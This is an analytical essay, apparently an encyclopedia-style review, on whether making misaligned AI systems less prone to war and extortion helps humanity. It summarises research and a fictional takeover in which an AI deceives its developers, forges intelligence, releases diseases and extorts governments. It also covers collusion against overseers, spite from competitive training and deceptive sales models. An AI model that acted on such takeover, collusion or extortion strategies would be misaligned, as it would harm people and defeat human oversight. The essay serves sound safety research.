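# Whether Reducing Conflict Among Misaligned AI Systems Is Good for Humanity

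## What the disagreement is about

Most AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from acting against the people who build and use them. A smaller literature covers what people can still do if that effort fails for several powerful systems that have different goals. Some researchers hold that wars, threats and extortion among such systems could do enormous damage, and that preventing them is worthwhile even after alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, has failed. Others think rivalry among the systems may be one of the few protections humans have left.

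Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have escaped their developers' control. They come from different companies and are roughly equal in strength. Each pursues a different goal, and neither goal includes human welfare. Computing power used for A's goal cannot be used for B's, so the two have a reason to fight over it. Humans still own the data centers both systems run on, the power plants that supply those centers, and the factories that make spare parts.

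A year earlier, a researcher finds a change to training that both companies would adopt. It would make A and B less likely to fight, but it would not make either of them share human goals. The disagreement is about whether she should give it to the companies.

### What can take the place of war

A *misaligned AI system* pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "misaligned" more widely, for any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. One of its examples is an early version of a leading chatbot, which told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. The dispute about A and B concerns systems that steadily pursue unintended goals and have the means to make progress toward them, which goes far beyond a single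 unintended threat.

A and B are in a *rivalry*, meaning they want incompatible things and have not agreed to act together. Rivals may fight, or they may go years without fighting. *Destructive conflict* means war, sabotage or carried-out threats that leave the parties with less in total than a settlement would have. An *exclusive settlement* divides what the AI systems want and gives humans no share, while an *inclusive settlement* also protects humans or gives them a share.

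These invented figures illustrate the difference. The world's industrial and computing capacity totals 100 units, and the row for war shows averages across the possible winners.

| Outcome | A controls | B controls | Humans control | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry without war | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| War | 15 | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| Inclusive settlement | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Exclusive settlement | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

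War is the worst outcome for A and B, but the worst outcome for humans is an exclusive settlement. If the researcher's change replaces a war with an inclusive settlement, humans go from 30 units to 50, but if it replaces the war with an exclusive settlement, they go from 30 to zero. If A and B would have remained rivals without ever fighting, humans would have had 60 units, so either settlement leaves them worse off. These conclusions depend on the figures, and a war that killed everyone slowly and painfully could easily be worse for people than an exclusive settlement. But three of the four rows involve no war, and the researcher needs to know which of them she is likely to get.

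The usual terms of game theory do not settle this for her. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a setting where the agents' aims partly clash and partly coincide. An outcome is on that frontier if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. War is off the frontier, because A, B and humans would all do better under the inclusive settlement. The outcomes in the other three rows are on it, including the one in which humans get nothing, because any unit for humans would have to come from A or B. So a settlement can be efficient and still leave everyone outside it with nothing. The survey uses a separate term, collusion, for cooperation that people do not want, such as between firms that ought to compete.

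An exclusive settlement is also not enough for A and B to collect their 50 units each while humans own the power plants. They would need a *joint takeover*, in which several AI systems act together to remove human control. How hard that is depends on *human leverage*, which is anything humans can give, withhold or do that changes what a powerful AI system chooses. Examples include electricity, repair work, legal permission and the option of telling A what B is planning. Some of this leverage depends on relations between the two systems. A threat to cut A's power is stronger if B would take A's place than if B has agreed to switch the power back on.

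### The two views

The *conflict-reduction view* starts from the premise that some futures are worse than others even if alignment fails. Systems that could turn the world's industry to war might kill billions of people through *collateral harm*, which is damage to people or other sentient beings that neither side in a conflict aims at or counts as a cost. Extortion could be worse still, because a threatener targets what its victim cares about and may do the damage if its demand fails. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, expects that losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the bargainers become more capable. People who can no longer decide what A and B want may still be able to affect whether the two go to war, and on this view they should try to prevent it.

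On the *rivalry view*, the researcher would be giving up a valuable check on both systems. A misaligned system has little to fear from anyone unless it has an equal, which may gain by exposing it, may bid against it for human help and may block it if it tries to seize everything. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) examines a series of worlds in which the human position gets steadily weaker. In one, the AI is already too strong for humans to punish but must still compete with rivals for what humans produce. In the next, it has no rivals. If A and B learn to settle their differences, humans may move from the first of these two worlds to something close to the second, facing what amounts to a single system with the resources of two. The war this was meant to prevent might never have happened anyway.

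The dispute is over facts that are hard to find out in advance. Nobody in it thinks that war between AI systems is good in itself, or that peace among them would make up for failed alignment. If A and B will reach a settlement whatever the researcher does, her choice makes little difference. If humans will have no leverage left, rivalry between A and B is of little value, since humans could not act on what an informant told them. The choice matters most when it is uncertain whether A and B will fight and humans still have something to lose.

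### Where the question came from

The conflict-reduction view originated at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering on a very large scale. The 2020 agenda, which Clifton wrote there, covers "cooperation failures", meaning potentially catastrophic inefficiencies in dealings among actors that have transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did). These failures include destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Clifton expected AI to change bargaining. Machines may be able to make more credible commitments than people can, model one another better, and rewrite themselves or build successors.

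The agenda also starts far from the rivalry view. Clifton thought that a world with a single dominant actor was, at first sight, better for avoiding cooperation failures, because after that actor has won there is nobody left to fight, but immediately added that the analysis is probably not so simple. Someone who counts on A and B to hold each other back wants to avoid a single winner.

Later the same year, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues (2020) set out a broader program for building the skills that cooperation requires. One of these is *commitment*, which binds an agent, or its successor, to a later action whatever it then prefers. Two parties who each do better by cheating can still cooperate if one of them can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does. Merchants and governments use contracts and treaties for much the same purpose. Dafoe and colleagues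 note that such conditional commitments can support threats as well as promises. A and B could also use conditional commitments to hold each other to an exclusive settlement.

In 2022, a sequence of posts by Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni made it a separate question whether any of this work is worth doing for AI systems that are already misaligned. They reasoned that if alignment were both necessary and sufficient for preventing conflict that humans would not endorse, separate work on conflict would be redundant. The third post, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), argues that alignment is not necessary (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). It concedes that steering a misaligned system's behavior in a conflict in any particular direction seems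 difficult, but it puts more hope in coarse changes to the system's goals.

The sequence gives the example of AI systems that guard vaults and report to human overseers. Suppose the overseers train several of them in a shared environment and keep whichever one earns the highest reward. Each system can then get ahead by lowering the others' rewards, and under some conditions training may produce *spite*, a desire to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. Even if the overseers have no idea what goals the systems will end up with, they can recognize that this kind of selection could encourage spite, and they can stop rewarding the systems competitively. The argument applies only until a system starts to behave well merely because it knows it is in training. The intended benefit is a lower chance of outcomes worse than extinction. The sequence notes that better cooperation might also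 help AI systems collude at humans' expense, but leaves that problem outside its scope.

Lukas Finnveden took a similar line in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), where he considers what traits people should prefer in misaligned AI systems that seize power or could do so. His list includes an absence of spite and a disposition to deal well with others of comparable strength. Those others include humans, at a stage when the AI systems have escaped control but humanity "still has a fighting chance". They also include other misaligned AI systems on Earth, though Finnveden finds the case for caring about their values weaker. This disposition could lead to an inclusive settlement if the system applies it to people as well as to its peers.

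Meanwhile, other researchers saw cooperation between AI systems as the danger and disagreed about whether humans could prevent it. In 2019, K. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed getting trustworthy answers from untrustworthy superintelligent systems by having many different ones propose solutions and criticize each other's. The plan fails if the systems collude, but Drexler argued that designers can readily prevent this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction from AI, disagreed. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he argued that having many equally powerful AGIs with different goals would not save anyone, in part because they would cooperate well enough to act as one.

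Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog *Bayesian Investor*, has worked on both problems. His *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) compares Yudkowsky's position with the hope, set out in a Foresight Institute book, that many different AIs would check and balance one another as the branches of the American government do. McCluskey expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two but could not tell which was closer. He expected AIs to have better tools for cooperation than people have, and so to cooperate more with each other than with humans. He observed that cats have trained people to feed them and pay for their medical care, yet people cooperate to spay cats without giving them a say. He concluded that checks and balances between AIs would at best leave humans "in a precarious position". He gave Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to work out something more stable.

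McCluskey's *Should AIs be Encouraged to Cooperate?* (2025) responds to a fictional scenario in which most humans die, mainly because the first AI able to attempt world conquest expects other AIs to become dangerous soon and strikes before they can. McCluskey would rather have such an AI negotiate, and he thought developers could easily nudge their systems that way, for instance by adding training examples in which AIs compromise. He found it odd that so much discussion of AI safety treats collusion between AIs as harmful. He wanted to suppress it only in fairly narrow circumstances, chiefly when people are checking whether an AI is deceiving them about something important. But he admitted that a general willingness to cooperate is probably easier to train than one that switches off during these checks. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) introduced a test of cooperation based on the board game Diplomacy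 and raised the same difficulty, saying it was unclear how to build cooperative skill into AI systems without also enabling collusion against their overseers.

McCluskey leaned slightly toward thinking that more cooperation is good. He put the chance that a leading AI would want to attempt that kind of conquest within ten years at under 5%. He worried more about a slow loss of human influence, helped along by subtle deception, than about wars of conquest, so he thought a nudge toward cooperation would be "fairly bad" if it made the slow loss more likely. He did not know whether it would. He thought the methods for catching deception probably don't depend much on whether AIs cooperate, but that cooperating AIs might manage to steer people away from using those methods. He wanted a deeper analysis than he had been able to give.

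His lean also depends on assuming that the AI is still mostly aligned with human interests when it becomes dangerous, and that any violence it commits is meant to protect its goals from other AIs. Two AIs like that would have some reason of their own to include humans in any deal they made. The assumption does not hold for A and B, which have no such reason and would include humans only if human leverage made it worth their while.

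## Why AI systems might fight instead of settling

A war between A and B would destroy resources that both want. Whatever the outcome, they could have agreed to the same division beforehand and kept what the war destroyed. Capable planners should foresee this, so it is puzzling that they would ever fight. Political scientists face the same puzzle about states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) set aside leaders who misjudge the harm war does or leave others to suffer it, and asked what could keep two rational parties from a deal that both prefer.

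### The deals that beat war

This example leaves humans out for now. Two AI systems, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100 units. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize, and each spends 10 units on the fighting. Each can therefore expect 40 units from fighting (half of 100, minus 10). Both would do better with any split that gives A more than 40 but less than 60 units, because B would then also get more than 40.

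In Fearon's notation, A wins with probability $p$, and the war costs A and B the shares $c_A$ and $c_B$ of the prize. The bargaining range runs from $p - c_A$ to $p + c_B$, so its width is the sum of the two costs. Changing the odds moves the range but doesn't close it. If A would win 90% of the time and war costs each side 10% of the prize, the range for A's share is 80% to 100%. B still has no reason to fight, because after costs a war would bring it nothing on average. Neither greed, unequal strength, nor the absence of a world government to forbid war is enough to explain one.

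The result assumes that the parties can divide the prize and do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Some AI goals might violate the first assumption. Suppose A's project needs 90 units and anything less is useless to it. An even split is then worth nothing to A, while a war at least gives it a chance. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since the parties can compensate each other in some other way or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. A coin toss for the whole prize would give A the same even chance as a war, without the destruction. But the loser might prefer to fight rather than accept the result.

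### Hidden strength

A and B can only aim for the bargaining range if they know where it is. Suppose A does not know how strong B is. A would win a war against a weak B 70% of the time, but against a strong B only 40% of the time. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A weak B expects 20 units from a war (30 minus 10), so it will let A take up to 80. A strong B expects 50 (60 minus 10), so it will let A take up to 50.

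That gives A two demands worth considering. It can ask for 50, which either kind of B will accept, or for 80, which a weak B will accept but a strong B will fight over. War is worth only 30 to A. If $q$ is the chance that B is weak, asking for 80 gets A an average of $80q + 30(1-q)$, or $30 + 50q$, which is more than 50 whenever $q$ is above 0.4. At $q = 0.5$ the average is 55, so A does best to ask for 80 and accept a 50% chance of war. Compared with asking for 50, A gains 5 units on average and B loses 15, so together they lose an average of 10 to the fighting.

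A strong B could tell A that it is strong, but a weak B would say the same thing to get a better deal. Fearon shows that if B loses nothing by making an announcement, A has no reason to change its demand, and the risk of war stays the same. To be believed, B has to do something that a weak B would lose too much by copying. Mobilizing an army may qualify, but it can also make war more likely.

One of Fearon's examples is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Beliefs like these can eliminate the bargaining range. If A and B each expected to win 70% of the time, each would insist on at least 60 of the 100 units. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not use that knowledge to get a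 better offer, because Russia would not have believed a boast, and explaining its war plan would have helped Russia counter it.

An AI system's strength could be just as hard to reveal. If A has found a way into B's data centers, telling B about it would let B fix the vulnerability. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a related obstacle, which is that parties who would both gain from sharing private information often cannot credibly promise not to exploit it afterwards. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a war between AI systems and people, and expects the two sides to disagree about who would win because AI capabilities are difficult to measure, such a war would involve new kinds of weapons, and the two sides may analyze the same information differently. The first two reasons also apply to A and B, but the third is weaker if their companies trained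 them in similar ways.

If there are more than two AI systems, system A may also fight system B to avoid looking weak to the others. Making a concession to B could reveal that war would hurt A badly, and the others might then press A for more concessions. Fearon notes that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

### Shifting power and first strikes

War can also break out when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose the prize yields 100 units this year and 100 next year, and whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. A would win 70% of the time today, but B is improving so quickly that A would win only 20% of the time by next year. If A attacks now, it can expect 70% of 200 units, minus 10, which is 130.

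B would like to give A enough to prevent a war, but the most it can offer this year is all 100 units. Next year B will be stronger and can push A down to 10 units, which is what a war would then be worth to A. Peace therefore offers A at most 110 units, less than it expects from war today, so A attacks. Both would do better if A took 70 units each year. A would get 140 in total, and B would get 60 instead of the 50 it can expect from war today. But nothing would force B to hand over the second 70 once it is stronger.

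Fearon points out that in this situation the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects to be attacked. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 2025, McCluskey responded to a fictional scenario with the same structure, in which an AI attempts conquest before others become dangerous. Goldstein expects the problem to be severe with AI, because capabilities can jump as developers add data and computing power, and AI systems may improve themselves.

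Uncertainty about motives can make the problem worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models two states, one of which is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. The other does not know whether its rival would use that advantage to override its sovereignty, and may attack as a precaution. The rising state therefore tries to prove that it would hold back. A rising AI system could find this hard, since its rival already knows that it wants the same resources. In Fearon's version of the problem, even perfect knowledge of the rising side's motives does not help, because that side is sure to use its new strength in bargaining.

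An advantage for whoever attacks first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. They also can't build trust over many rounds, because the first betrayal would kill one of them.

In the earlier example with a one-year prize and even odds, if whichever system strikes first wins 60% of the time, each needs at least 50 units to hold back, so only an even split can last. If the first striker wins 65% of the time, each needs 55, and no split can last. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages this large have rarely caused wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. A smaller advantage still narrows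 the range of splits that both systems would accept, which leaves less room for error when strength is also hidden. It is unclear whether AI systems would have such an advantage. A well-prepared cyberattack might disable a rival before it could respond, but a rival with copies in many places would be hard to disable.

### Incompatible commitments

B's problem in the two-year example was that it could not commit to sharing the prize later. An AI system might be able to do this by building a successor that must follow fixed instructions others can inspect. The ability to commit in this way would help B, but it could also start a war that would not otherwise happen.

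A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each AI needs some time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either finds out about the other's, and their successors' demands then add up to 120% of the resource.

The first example shows why locking in a demand is tempting. Suppose A and B would otherwise split the 100 units evenly. If only A locks in a demand for 60, B can do no better than accept 40, which is also what it would get from a war, so A gains 10 units. If both lock in, they fight and end up with 40 each, but A would also have got 40 by giving way to B. A therefore has nothing to lose by locking in, and the same is true of B. If both do it, they lose 20 units in total compared with an even split.

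A more destructive war would make both sides more careful. If fighting cost each side 30 units, war would be worth only 20 to each, and A would lose 20 units by locking in if B had already done so. A would then lock in only if it thought the chance that B had already done so was below one in three.

A could try to avoid conflict through a conditional commitment, telling its successor to demand 60% unless B has made an incompatible commitment. According to the agenda, A might refuse to include this condition because if B sees that A's successor will back down when challenged, B can make a high demand of its own and wait. B might leave the condition out of its own commitment for the same reason.

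An AI system might even change its own goals to bargain better. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that this could help it make promises and threats and resist blackmail, provided that others can at least partly observe its goals. If system A really enjoyed punishing anyone who refused it, system B would have little reason to think A was bluffing.

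### Spite

So far A has been indifferent to B's losses, but a spiteful A would welcome them. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton count vengefulness and hatred of a particular group as spite, but not punishment meant purely to deter future offenses. They expect spite to make war more likely because it makes the losses from fighting easier to accept and victory more rewarding.

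In the hidden-strength example, suppose A takes enough satisfaction in the damage war does to B to cancel its own war cost of 10. A war with a strong B is then worth 40 to A instead of 30, and the risky demand is worth $40 + 40q$. The risky demand now beats the safe one when $q$ is above 0.25, rather than 0.4.

| Chance that B is weak | Value to A of demanding 50 | Value of demanding 80, no spite | Value of demanding 80, with spite |
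|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 40 | 48 |
| 30% | 50 | 45 | 52 |
| 40% | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 55 | 60 |

If B has a 30% chance of being weak, an A without spite makes the safe demand and there is no war. A spiteful A facing the same B asks for 80, which raises the chance of war to 70%.

If A cared only about how far it came out ahead of B, its threshold would be the same. It would value each outcome at its own units minus B's, so an even split would be worth 0, a weak B's surrender 60 and a war with a strong B −20. The risky demand is then better when $80q$ is more than 20. If both systems thought this way and had even odds of winning, the range of 40 to 60 would shrink to 50. Fighting takes the same amount from both and leaves the gap between them unchanged, so settling would no longer save them anything. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*,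 allow for cases like this when they warn that a conflict that is costly for people might not be costly by the AI systems' own standards.

### How training could produce spite

Competitive training can reward a system for harming others. Suppose a system can give up 5 points to destroy 10 of its opponent's. This move lowers the system's own score, so it is penalized if developers select on that score, but it is rewarded if they select whichever system finishes ahead, because the system gains 5 points relative to its opponent.

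In the standard model of evolutionary game theory, a strategy spreads when its payoff is above the population's average, and spite dies out because it lowers the payoff of whoever practices it. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) recounts that Morgan and Steiglitz changed this rule in 2003 so that a strategy spreads according to its own payoff minus its opponent's. Spite can survive under that rule. The number of competitors may also matter. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) reports that, in an evolutionary model of bargaining with strong selection, spite was more common in populations of 10 or 20 than in a population of 100. A developer choosing among a few candidate models would be closer to the small populations, though the bargaining model is weak evidence about AI training.

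Macé and colleagues describe other ways a system could become spiteful, besides selection on relative performance. Training might favor a spiteful system because others believe its threats and give in. A system that learns by imitating people might copy their habit of retaliating even when it does them no good. Spite could also come from a lesson that generalizes badly. For example, a group of systems might learn to cooperate because any cheating would bring permanent punishment. If none of them ever cheats, none ever has to punish, so training never corrects a system that would punish far too harshly.

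Experiments with current systems support parts of this account. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes agents whose reward fell when a peer succeeded. Harmful moves against the peer came from the combination of this relative objective, the agent's ability to see that it was losing, and a permitted action that would turn the peer's lead into its own. Nobody had told the agents to misbehave. In one scenario, 43 of the 44 violations came from an agent that could not get the slot it needed at that moment. But these agents stood to gain from hurting their peers, so their behavior does not show spite. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing for spite in *neuralFOMO*. They found that some language models would give up part of their own gain to reduce a peer's advantage, while others maximized their own gain.

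Training AI systems to succeed in competition can change their behavior in unintended ways. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. This is evidence about dishonesty, and competitive training may not affect spite in the same way. Hammond and colleagues (2025) listed as an open question whether rewarding agents for relative rather than absolute performance makes them more prone to conflict.

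Whether AI agents learn to cooperate can also depend on which opponents they train against. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. Agents that trained against a varied pool of opponents learned to cooperate, while those that trained only against one other learning agent ended up cheating each other. The varied pool led to cooperation because it taught agents to work out what kind of opponent they faced and adapt to it. However, other agents learned to extort opponents that adapted in this way.

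### Would more capable systems avoid the waste?

Clifton and colleagues argue that capability alone does not ensure a settlement. A and B could therefore fail to reach a deal that saves them 20 units even if they were far better at bargaining than any human government. In the hidden-strength example, A knew the odds, calculated correctly and accepted an even chance of war. A more intelligent A with the same information would have made the same demand. Hammond and colleagues also trace bargaining failures to the parties' incentives, which general progress in AI may not change.

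This reply is right about A's reasoning, but more capable systems might also have more options. Suppose B could prove how strong it is, perhaps by letting A inspect its code. A strong B would do so and keep its 50 units. If B showed nothing, A would conclude that B was weak and ask for 80, and B would accept, so neither case would lead to war. Hammond and colleagues describe work by DiGiovanni and Clifton in which agents reveal private information on the condition that doing so will not leave them worse off. They note that this may be easier for AI systems, since others can read their code. Disclosure would not help B if its strength depended on secrecy, as Japan's did in 1904.

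Better commitments could likewise avert a preventive war. If B could bind its successor to hand over 70 units next year, A would have no reason to attack now. But the same ability also leads to incompatible demands for 60% each. Whether it makes war more or less likely depends largely on whether A and B can check what the other has done before they commit.

Greater capability would not make a spiteful system give up its spite. Macé and colleagues expect agents to protect their preferences from change, so they worry more about spite than about bad bargaining habits that a system could unlearn. The argument by Miller and colleagues suggests that a system might still drop its spite if others otherwise refused to deal with it. It might also become more spiteful if that got it better terms.

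The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts much of the objection. Its researchers expect advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. These are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. But the researchers do not think this is overwhelmingly likely, because an AI system, or the people still supervising it, might make an early commitment that rules out such a change later. They are also unsure whether general progress in AI will carry over to careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and say the models they have tried were mostly poor at it.

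We can't infer from this how often A and B would fight. Goldstein thinks the chance of war between AI systems and humanity is substantial, but he starts from the fact that most conflicts do not end in war. The objection is most convincing for mature systems that can inspect each other thoroughly and have not yet made binding commitments. It is weaker earlier, when A and B can already lock in demands but cannot yet verify each other's strength or promises.

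## How their wars and threats would hurt people

Nobody knows how often systems like A and B would fight, but a war between them could hurt people badly even if it had nothing to do with people. Some of the harm would occur whatever the two systems wanted. For example, a missile aimed at a data center could miss and hit a hospital. Other harm depends on somebody caring about the victims. A threat to kill hostages is pointless unless someone who could meet the demand wants the hostages to live.

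### People in the way

Collateral harm requires only that people live where the fighting happens and that neither side gives any weight to their losses. A and B run in data centers that draw on the same power grids as homes, hospitals and water pumps. Suppose B can disable A by destroying a grid, which uses 5 units of B's resources and kills a million people, or by sabotaging A's cooling systems, which uses 6 units and kills nobody. If B gives no weight to people, it destroys the grid to save one unit, though it would choose the sabotage if it valued those million lives at even 2 units.

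Human armies kill civilians too, but voters, allies and courts can punish them for it. Opposing armies sometimes observe limits that both find obvious, such as a border or a ban on one type of weapon. Goldstein worries that AI systems and humans at war might not find such limits. A and B might find it easier to agree on limits with each other, but they would choose limits that protected what they valued.

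The argument also assumes that the war is physical. A and B might fight mostly by hacking, spreading propaganda and maneuvering for position, and the weaker one might give up as soon as it saw it couldn't win. A war like that could leave the power grid intact and kill nobody.

### Why most people die in Clymer's scenario

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), a story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, prompted McCluskey to ask whether developers should encourage AIs to cooperate. Clymer describes the story as a sample from the most devastating futures he finds plausible, not as a prediction.

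In the story, an AI system called U3 hides its real goals from the company that built it and takes over the company's computers. Some rival AIs are loyal to their own developers and warn that U3 is deceiving people, but officials ignore them because the companies that are behind have an obvious interest in slowing the leader down. U3 secretly replaces some of its rivals with imitations that share its goals, while others are too well defended to attack.

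The remaining rivals grow stronger and more numerous, and U3 decides it can't wait for governments to put it in charge of their armies and economies. It forges intelligence that starts a war between the United States and China, and the two countries use up most of their long-range missiles. Then it releases engineered diseases, offers vaccines to governments that surrender, and builds its own industry from hidden bases. By January 2027, only 3% of the world's population is alive.

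U3 causes most of these deaths deliberately, because human armies and industry stand in its way. Few are collateral harm from the fighting between AI systems, which takes place inside data centers and which people hardly notice.

In *Should AIs be Encouraged to Cooperate?*, McCluskey blames the killing mainly on U3's fear of other AIs. A commenter on the post argued instead that the cause was how deeply U3's goals diverged from human interests. Once U3 no longer needs people to run an economy, it gains more by taking their property than by trading with them. On this account, making U3 more willing to cooperate with other AIs would not have helped. It would have needed a reason to cooperate with humans, and giving it one would still have meant solving the alignment problem.

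The story supports part of each explanation. U3 is already plotting against its developers when its only concern is to avoid discovery, which fits the commenter's view. But Clymer writes that U3 is "racing to preempt" its rivals and takes a more violent path than it would have liked. After the war, U3's human soldiers tell survivors that other AI systems with colder goals would otherwise have done the same, which Clymer calls "a partial truth". By the end, U3 no longer needs human workers, but it keeps the survivors alive under glass domes because it has "a grain of morality" left and doing so takes few resources.

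So U3 takes control because of its goals, but its rivals help explain why it acts so quickly and kills so many people. If it had settled with them, it might have waited for governments to hand over power, and far more people might have lived, though they would still have lost control of their future. The settlement might also have protected people, since some of the rivals were loyal to humans and could have insisted on it. A settlement between A and B would not have that advantage.

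McCluskey became less hopeful about his proposal as he wrote. He concluded that a nudge toward cooperation would make a big difference only if the leading AI thought it might win a war but wasn't sure. He thought it more likely that the AI would either see that it couldn't win or see a clear need for war and be able to win. He still thought even a tiny reduction in the chance of eight billion deaths was worth a lot.

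### A race that neither system can afford to slow down

U3's slight moral concern is enough to save the survivors because saving them takes so few of its resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that if AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth that ruined the Earth's environment. But sparing people would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and would use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a very weak preference for human survival could be enough for them to keep people alive.

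Redwood Research puts the chance that AI systems would have at least a weak motive of this kind at about 85%, and the chance that a weak motive would not be enough at about 20%. It might not be enough if several systems are in a race and can't coordinate. Suppose A and B are competing for 100 units of resources, and each values human survival at 1 unit. A lone system would lose almost nothing by growing slowly enough to keep the Earth livable. In a race, however, a system that slows down by itself loses 10 units to the other and saves no one, because the other system ruins the environment anyway.

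| What the systems do | A's resources | Do people survive? | Total value to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 | Yes | 51 |
| Only A slows down | 40 | No | 40 |
| Only B slows down | 60 | No | 60 |
| Neither slows down | 50 | No | 50 |

A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So they both go fast, everyone dies, and each system gets a payoff of 50 when it could have had 51. An agreement they could enforce would save humanity, even though each system cares fifty times as much about its half of the resources as about human survival.

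This is a strong argument for reducing conflict between systems that are badly misaligned but not completely indifferent to people. It fails if they give people no weight, because then neither gains from a joint slowdown. It also matters which of them wants to grow. If only B did, its growth would go ahead unless A made a deal with B or fought to stop it. A war might then save people, but A would have to win it while doing less damage than B's factories would have.

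Some alignment researchers think competition between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die out after an AI takeover. Others expect one system to pull ahead too quickly for a long race. Which view is right depends on how evenly matched the systems are, which also determines whether there is a rivalry that humans could benefit from.

Redwood Research also points out that the more AI systems escape control, the more likely it is that at least one of them would benefit from killing a large part of the population, for instance with a pandemic. If each of ten systems independently had a 5% chance of being in that position, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them was. That system's bid for power could kill a great many people even if it failed.

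### Threats against people

A misaligned AI may kill people in a war because it doesn't care about them, but it would threaten to kill them only if somebody else did. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes an AI system that controls valuable resources and has learned what humans want. Another system that wanted those resources could threaten to do whatever would most effectively violate human preferences, such as killing people.

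Suppose the developers of a third system, C, managed to give it some concern for human life. A wants 10 units that C controls and threatens to kill a million people unless C hands them over. If C values those lives at 30 units, it does better to hand over the 10. If C places no value on the lives, it ignores the threat and A gets nothing. A would not want to carry out the threat at that point because, as Clifton notes, causing harm uses resources and may provoke retaliation. A may therefore have to commit in advance to carrying out the threat for C to believe it.

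A may also be unsure how much C cares. Say there is an 80% chance that C values the million lives at 30 units and a 20% chance that it values them at only 5. A would lose 2 units by carrying out the threat. A can demand 4 units, which C will accept in either case, or demand 10 and risk a 20% chance of refusal. Demanding 10 gets A an average of 7.6 units (80% of 10, minus 20% of 2), so A commits itself to that demand. The million people then have a 20% chance of dying, because C will refuse if it values their lives at only 5 units. If A had known that C was completely indifferent to them, it would have had no reason to threaten them.

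*Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether groups with different values could reach a good future by trading with one another, treats threats as a serious obstacle. In one example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

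The losses could be much larger if some threats were carried out, because causing harm may take fewer resources than doing enough good to make up for it. If one unit of resources spent on harm cancels the good done by 50 other units, then spending 2% of the world's resources on carried-out threats would cancel all the good done with the other 98%. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that the future could "even end up worse than nothing" if nobody prevents such threats. The evidence behind these warnings is thin. The essay says that its discussion of threats is not based on deep study, and that there is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

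Although neither A nor B cares about people, both could have reason to threaten them, because in the example people still own the power plants and care about other people. A could threaten to destroy a city unless the operators cut off B's electricity, and B could threaten to destroy another city if they did. The operators could not satisfy both systems, and their control of the power supply, which was supposed to protect them, would be the reason for both threats.

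Clymer's story includes extortion of this kind. After U3's diseases have killed a fifth of the population and seem likely to kill half within two weeks, it offers vaccines in return for surrender. Russia accepts. The United States and China ignore the offer and launch nuclear missiles at Russian cities. U3 doesn't need to care about human life for this threat to work, and it doesn't need a rival AI system. A rival would give U3 more reasons to make such demands, because U3 would have to stop people from helping the rival as well as from resisting.

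### Suffering as a weapon

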